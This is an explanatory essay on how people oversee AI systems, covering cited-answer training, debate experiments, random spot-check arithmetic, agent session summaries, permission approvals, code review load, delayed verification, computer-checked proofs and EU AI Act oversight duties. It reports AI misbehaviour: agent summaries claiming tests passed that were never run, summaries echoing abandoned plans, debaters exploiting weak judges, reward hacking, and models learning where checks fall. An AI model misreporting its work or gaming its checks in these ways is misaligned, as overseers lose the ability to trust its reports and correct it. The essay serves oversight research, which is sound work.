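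The best version generated 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. A separate group of raters, shown the answers without citations, preferred them to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time. But Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. One of the model's answers to a user was that thinking about a wish could make it come true, with a quote from an unreliable website as support.

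DeepMind's GopherCite reduced the rater's work further. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to give an answer with a single quotation, and software ensured that the quotation matched the source word for word. Raters decided whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose between two answers. The reward model, like the raters, received the quotation without the rest of the document.

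On short factual questions, raters found 50.4% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported after basic training, and 80.0% when the reward model picked the best of 64 candidates. Reference answers written by people scored 83.5%. On questions that needed an explanation, reinforcement learning and picking the best of 16 raised the share from 36.4% to 66.9%. Each test had about 120 questions, so these figures could be off by about seven points. The reward model also helped decide when GopherCite should say "I don't know". When it answered only the 70% of questions where its answers scored highest, raters found more than 90% of its short answers and more than 80% of its explanations plausible and supported.

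As in training, the raters who judged the final answers for these percentages saw only the quotation, so they could have approved an answer that the next sentence of the source contradicted.

On a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters accepted this answer, although they had been instructed to reject answers they knew to be false. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers, because a model that must quote a source will have trouble finding a page that says Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

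### Debate over a hidden passage

When a model chooses its own evidence, training may give it no incentive to show the rater passages that contradict its answer. To solve this, Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, the honest side should usually win, and models trained to win debates should learn to be honest.

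Researchers have mostly tested this on reading questions with one right and one wrong answer. Early experiments gave judges only a brief look at the story. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had freelance writers argue for each answer and pick up to three short extracts as evidence. Judges had 90 seconds. With only the story, they chose the right answer 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers selected the wrong answer. Adding the extracts raised accuracy to 72.3% to 74.0%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to 67.7% to 71.7%. About a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

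The arguments may have failed because neither side had replied to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals and gave judges five minutes. Judges were 74.8% accurate without the arguments and 72.2% accurate with the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance. They could still search the story themselves, so a debate had less to add.

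Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judge. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could reveal short extracts, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges almost always started close to 50:50 and could ask questions after each round.

The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single adviser who has been assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. On average, they saw 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy. However, the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began and with a different mix of participants, so part of the ten-point gap may have other causes.

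Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 revealed much less of the story in each round than human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Khan and colleagues got better results with a newer GPT-4 model by having it write 16 versions of each argument and selecting the most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't see the story were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In earlier research, people who could read the story scored about 89% on similar questions. A debate was at most 900 words, which takes about four minutes to read, compared with over 20 minutes for a typical story.

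| Experiment | What judges could see | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, no rebuttals | Story for 90 seconds, extracts | 72.3% to 74.0% | 67.7% to 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Story for five minutes, extracts | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Genuine quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
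| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Genuine quotations only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Genuine quotations only | 60% (unaided), 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is the best reason to prefer debate for training, since RLHF tends to make models more persuasive whether or not they are right.

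Consultancy is a harsh baseline, though, because few real AI systems are wrong half the time. Someone who accepted every answer from a model that was right 95% of the time would be more accurate than the average judge in all of these experiments, but would miss every error. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how judges rely on AI advice, also cites researchers who object to consultancy as a benchmark.

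In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a newer experiment that used questions with no hidden text. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%. So debate can help people who start out wrong, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers, and far below the 88% that judges reached when they had genuine quotations. The topics and judges also differed, so the quotations may explain only part of that gap.

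AI judges are cheaper than people, but debate helped them less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Researchers have started to use debate in training itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and the judge's verdict is the training reward. Carro and colleagues describe two other results from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developers wanted) than standard training on AI feedback. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker AI judge, accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Debate may therefore reduce the problem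 that Wen and colleagues found, but it doesn't remove it.

### What a genuine quotation proves

Quotations probably account for much of debate's benefit. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were less accurate when they saw only the arguments than when they saw both arguments and quotations, and more accurate when they saw only the quotations. This matches the earlier finding that extracts helped human judges but arguments didn't. Without quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a different story, and a judge who can't see the original can't tell.

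Even when a quotation is genuine, the judge still has to work out who is speaking, whether the words are meant literally and what they imply. In one of the stories that Parrish and colleagues used, a spaceship's computer begs its human captives not to hurt themselves because its masters would be displeased. One writer quoted this to support the right answer, that the ship's main concern was to deliver the humans unharmed. The opposing writer quoted the same lines to argue that the masters were bounty hunters, who never appear in the story.

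No quotation can show that the story has no bounty hunters, but a debate judge can infer it when the other side never quotes a passage about them, since a debater who found one would have used it. This inference is reliable only if the debater searched the story thoroughly. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater made.

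With a single adviser, the judge has to think of the missing evidence and ask for it. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge failed to get the key passage from a dishonest adviser. A rater who sees one answer with one quotation is in an even weaker position because there is usually nobody to ask. GopherCite's quotations could be accurate and still come from a study that several others had failed to replicate.

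The stories in these experiments were short enough for both debaters to read in full. If the evidence is spread across hundreds of papers, an honest debater may not find the one that exposes a misleading quotation, and the judge may wrongly take that debater's silence as agreement.

### How often to check at random

Raters don't have to check everything to discourage unsupported claims. Suppose that such a claim earns a model g more than an honest alternative when nobody checks it, and loses P when a check catches it. If raters check a random share p of claims and never make a mistake, an unsupported claim gains on average

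(1 − p) × g − p × P

This is negative, and so training discourages the claim, when

p > g / (g + P)

With g = 1 and P = 9, raters have to check more than 10% of claims. The threshold is 20% with P = 4 and 50% with P = 1.

Even with a very large penalty, raters need to check enough claims for the model to learn from the penalties it receives. Setting P = 99 lowers the threshold to 1%, but checking at that rate would produce few penalties. If 5% of 16,000 claims are unsupported, checking 1% of the claims would catch about eight unsupported ones, while checking 10% would catch about 80.

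The penalty also has to apply only to unsupported claims. A reward model that sees only the answer and its quotation gives the same score to a supported claim and an unsupported one that looks identical. Penalizing the unsupported claim then lowers the supported claim's score too, and the chatbot may learn to avoid a style of writing instead of checking its sources. Developers can prevent this by applying the penalty directly to the answer that failed the check, or by giving the reward model the source.

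Economists have long studied how occasional checks can keep reports honest. Robert Townsend analysed the idea in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, a borrower knows how well a business has done, but an investor must pay for an audit to find out. If audits can't be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower makes a fixed repayment, and the investor pays for an audit only when the borrower claims to be unable to afford it. Townsend also showed that random audits can do better, because the risk of an audit deters false reports even when no audit takes place. The spot-check condition is a much simpler version of this argument.

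Townsend's investor commits to the audits in advance. A developer would find that commitment hard to keep, because once a model stops making unsupported claims, the checks find no errors and start to seem like a waste of money. If the developer then stops checking but continues training, the training will reward unsupported claims again.

Audits in Townsend's model also always reveal the truth, whereas raters miss errors. If a check catches an unsupported claim with probability s, the required rate rises to

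p > g / (s × (g + P))

In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, people failed to catch 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF on ratings from a similar task, so s was about 59%. After RLHF, s was about 35%. With g = 1 and P = 9, the required checking rate would rise from 17% to 29%. Training can therefore weaken the checks that are supposed to correct it. If s is less than g / (g + P), even checking every claim isn't enough.

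*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) takes a similar approach to conversations in which a person checks a single AI system's claims. Its mathematical guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone relying on these guarantees has to measure both rates, for example by planting errors.

Random checks also become less effective if a model can learn where they happen. If unsupported claims about web pages often lead to a penalty and those about books never do, training will shift unsupported claims from web pages to books, even without any planning by the model. The spot-check condition therefore has to hold separately for every type of claim the model can distinguish, including claims from long documents, paywalled articles and sources in other languages.

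Raters who choose what to check will tend to avoid long sources. With the earlier mix of 45-second and 25-minute sources, checking a random 10% of all claims takes an average of 77 seconds per claim. Checking 20% of the claims with short sources and none of the others takes only 4.5 seconds per claim and gives the same overall rate of 10%, but it does nothing to deter unsupported claims about long sources.

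## Overseeing AI agents whose work takes long to check

An AI agent takes actions as well as answering questions. Its overseer is the person responsible for approving, correcting or stopping its work. The source to check is the agent's own record of the commands it ran, the files it read or changed and the messages it sent. The overseer rarely has time to read the whole record, much like a rater given three minutes with a long story.

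### The record and the summary

When a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code finishes a task, it writes a short summary, which is often all the overseer reads. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared summaries with records in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary covered 9.4% of its session's actions.

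A summary of an agent's work has to leave out most actions to stay short. Some summaries also include things that didn't happen, which is a bigger problem. One included the claim "All tests pass", although the agent had searched the test files but never run them. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the record for only 36. They drew these 99 mostly from claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, so the supported share across all claims is probably higher.

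The summaries gave little warning of trouble. They left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where developers later had to change its code than in other sessions. Agents also skipped about 28% of the steps in their stated plans, and the further they strayed from a plan, the more the summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the record. An overseer who approved the plan may be reassured by a summary that matches it, even when the work went differently.

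An overseer can detect some harm only by checking the record of what an agent did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies full invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the overseer has to look at earlier steps to see the problem. Yet only 20% of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

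### How long a day's record takes to read

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, or four hours per working day. Each prompt leads to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. If a developer sends a prompt every six minutes, a day's use comes to roughly 40 prompts, 400 actions and 96,000 words, about the length of a novel.

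At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for prose, reading all this takes 6 hours 40 minutes. Code takes longer to read, and the total excludes the files the agent read. Even with a prompt only every 12 minutes, the reading takes 3 hours 20 minutes.

An overseer with two hours a day could read 30% of the larger record. Three such agents would produce 20 hours of reading a day, and the overseer could cover 10% of it.

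Checking only the summaries is much quicker. A typical session has about four prompts, so the day has ten sessions and perhaps 40 summary claims. Comparing these with the record at 45 seconds each takes half an hour. This leaves most of the 400 actions unread, but reading a random sample of them could show whether the summaries leave out anything serious.

A better display of the record may save time without catching more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the third, a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but didn't clearly improve their accuracy. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display than with the old one.

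### Approving one action at a time

Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Nearly all of the requests may be harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, perhaps because a plan is about what they want, which they know better than the agent does.

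Planted errors are a better test. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6%.

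Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers didn't have their own projects at risk. The announcement also omits how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the test, and a system could catch most dangerous commands simply by blocking too much. Even so, a 13.6% detection rate is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

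People do better when they can see how an action relates to earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests, half of them unsafe, shown with one of four displays.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
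| The user's instructions and the full record as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. People with the short description caught 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. This is probably partly because half of the requests were unsafe and people were looking for them.

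Whether the fuller display is worth the time depends on how common unsafe requests are. The last display takes about 17 seconds longer per request than the first, or 4.7 hours for 1,000 requests. If 50 of the 1,000 are unsafe, it stops about 15 more of them, with 18 minutes of extra review time for each. If only one is unsafe, each extra unsafe action stopped takes about 15 hours. Careful review therefore makes most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

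In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 76.6% of developers said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but a third said they had become less careful over time. Wu and colleagues found that among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, since the figure was 70% among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who knew of none.

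Letting people set rules in advance isn't an obvious solution either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Salerno and colleagues report that people's own rules blocked fewer actions beyond the assigned task than either having people decide on each action or having a model review each one. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task.

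### Do experienced users step in at the right moments?

Anthropic argues that good oversight doesn't require approving every step, as long as people can step in when it matters. Its main evidence comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns (the work that follows one prompt) to interrupting about 9%.

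These figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. They fit the idea that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed, but they also have a simpler explanation. Someone who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing a request, but has to interrupt it once they stop approving steps. Interruptions would then rise even if people corrected the agent no more often than before.

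In Anthropic's data, the most common reason people gave for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Developers who gave agents more freedom didn't use more safeguards. People seem to be better at noticing when an agent is doing the wrong task than when it is working dangerously.

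Users make most corrections after the agent has finished a turn. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions and found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the result in another 45.7%. Objecting afterwards is soon enough if the agent has designed a function badly, but it may be too late if the agent has deleted a database.

Researchers can't show that experienced users interrupt at the right moments without knowing which turns contained a harmful action. Suppose ten turns in 1,000 did. Users who interrupted 9% of turns at random would stop about one of the ten, while users with good timing might stop seven at the same interruption rate. The published rates would be identical in both cases.

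Researchers could test whether users interrupt agents in time by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions and recording whether each interruption came before the action took effect. They should follow the same users as they gain experience, on tasks of similar difficulty, because people who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up. They should also record how many agents each person was running, because someone reading one session can't interrupt a mistake in another. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed.

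### The cost of reviewing AI-written code

Software teams usually have a colleague review each code change before it joins the shared project. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median developer spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. The survey has no earlier figure for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of those hours AI has added.

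It does suggest that reviewing code has become harder. Since colleagues began writing code with AI, 56% of developers have found it harder to keep up with reviews, and 22% have found it easier. Oversized changes have become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. 47% now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, compared with 19% who do so less often.

Using AI to review the code hasn't solved this. Developers mostly said it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. They reported slightly more, perhaps because heavy workloads had led them to try it.

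*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that AI can reduce the work of producing a code change without reducing the work of reviewing it. The person submitting the change then saves time while the reviewer spends more, and neither has to consider the total work for the team. Reviewers also spend some of their time on code that nobody keeps. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of agent-written code ended up in the saved project.

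AI-written code may also need closer review. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, an automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security problems per line as in code that people wrote themselves. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by time spent, and running the code had an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes and 4.91 for AI-written ones. Running a program helps reviewers find out whether it works, but it won't show them that the agent read a password file while writing it.

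### When the truth arrives later

Someone with enough hours or money could do the checks discussed so far right away. Other checks have to wait, because the answer depends on something that hasn't happened yet. Nobody can confirm an agent's sales forecast for next June before next June, and a fault in a program may appear only after weeks of use.

Spending money can sometimes speed up part of a slow check. For example, a company could test a forecasting agent on past years, although the model's training data may include the outcomes. For the parts that money can't speed up, an overseer has four main options.

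| Option | Main cost | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Lost benefit during the delay | The answer will arrive anyway, as with a forecast | Waiting can't expose a fault that appears only in use |
| Take reversible steps | Backups and slower work | Someone will notice a fault while they can still undo it | Nobody can take back leaked data |
| Release in stages | A delay for most users | Faults show up quickly in a small group | A small group may not meet a rare fault |
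| Audit later | Storing and reading records | People can repair the harm or learn for next time | The harm has already happened |

Suppose an agent rewrites a shop's payment page. The new page has a 5% chance of a fault that would cost $5,000 a day and take ten days to notice. Otherwise, it earns an extra $100 a day. Releasing it to everyone risks an average loss of $2,500. Releasing it to a tenth of customers for ten days reduces that to $250 and gives up about $855 in extra earnings, so the staged release is clearly better.

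But that assumes the shop notices the fault in ten days however many customers use the page. If it notices only after a certain number of failed payments, a tenth of the customers will take 100 days to reach that number. The average loss is then $2,500 again, and the delay costs another $8,550. A staged release helps only if someone watches the first group more closely or the fault is obvious to anyone who encounters it.

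Few of an agent's actions are permanent, so an overseer can pause the agent to check each of those. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions taken through its programming interface are irreversible, although Claude classified the actions one at a time. At that rate, a day of 400 actions would include about three irreversible ones, and an overseer could spend five minutes on each. This wouldn't catch every danger, because several harmless-looking steps can lead to a harmful one, as in the invoice example. Many users would accept these pauses, since 65% in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

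It makes sense to store records even when nobody has time to read them now, because a later audit is impossible without them. But if developers train a model on an approval before the audit, the audit comes too late to correct that round of training.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, some checks that used to take a great deal of work became much easier in 2026. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps under fixed logical rules. The proof has to be in a formal language, and translating it used to take people years. AI agents can now do much of that work. Because the checker tests every step, the reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof or read the record of how they found it.

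In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which is roughly a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, so at an hour a page, one person would need more than seven years of full-time work to check it. Dozens of agents produced the formal version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

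A person still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because proof-checking software can't test whether it matches the claim made in ordinary language. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds. The proof applies when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science explains in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Both proofs are correct, and the same headline could describe either, so a reader has to look at the assumptions to tell them apart.

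The reader must also check the definitions, which can differ from everyday usage. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A theorem stating that each term of a sequence of natural numbers minus the next is zero therefore means only that the sequence never decreases, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it would mean that the sequence never changes. Finally, the reader should confirm that the proof has no gaps or extra assumptions, which Lean can list automatically.

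All this may still require an expert, but it involves far less reading than checking the whole proof. The same approach works for software when someone can state exactly what a program must do, but most requests people make of agents, such as "tidy up the customer database", don't provide an exact statement to check the work against.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, so the article doesn't cover most coding agents. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for problems and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse the output and stop the system. Finally, they must be able to keep in mind the tendency to rely too much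 on a machine.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't specify how much time overseers need or how many systems one person may oversee. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require anyone to read them. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, or that oversight isn't effective without it. An organisation that gave one person two hours a day to oversee three agents with 20 hours of records would break no explicit limit, but could have trouble showing that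 the oversight was effective.
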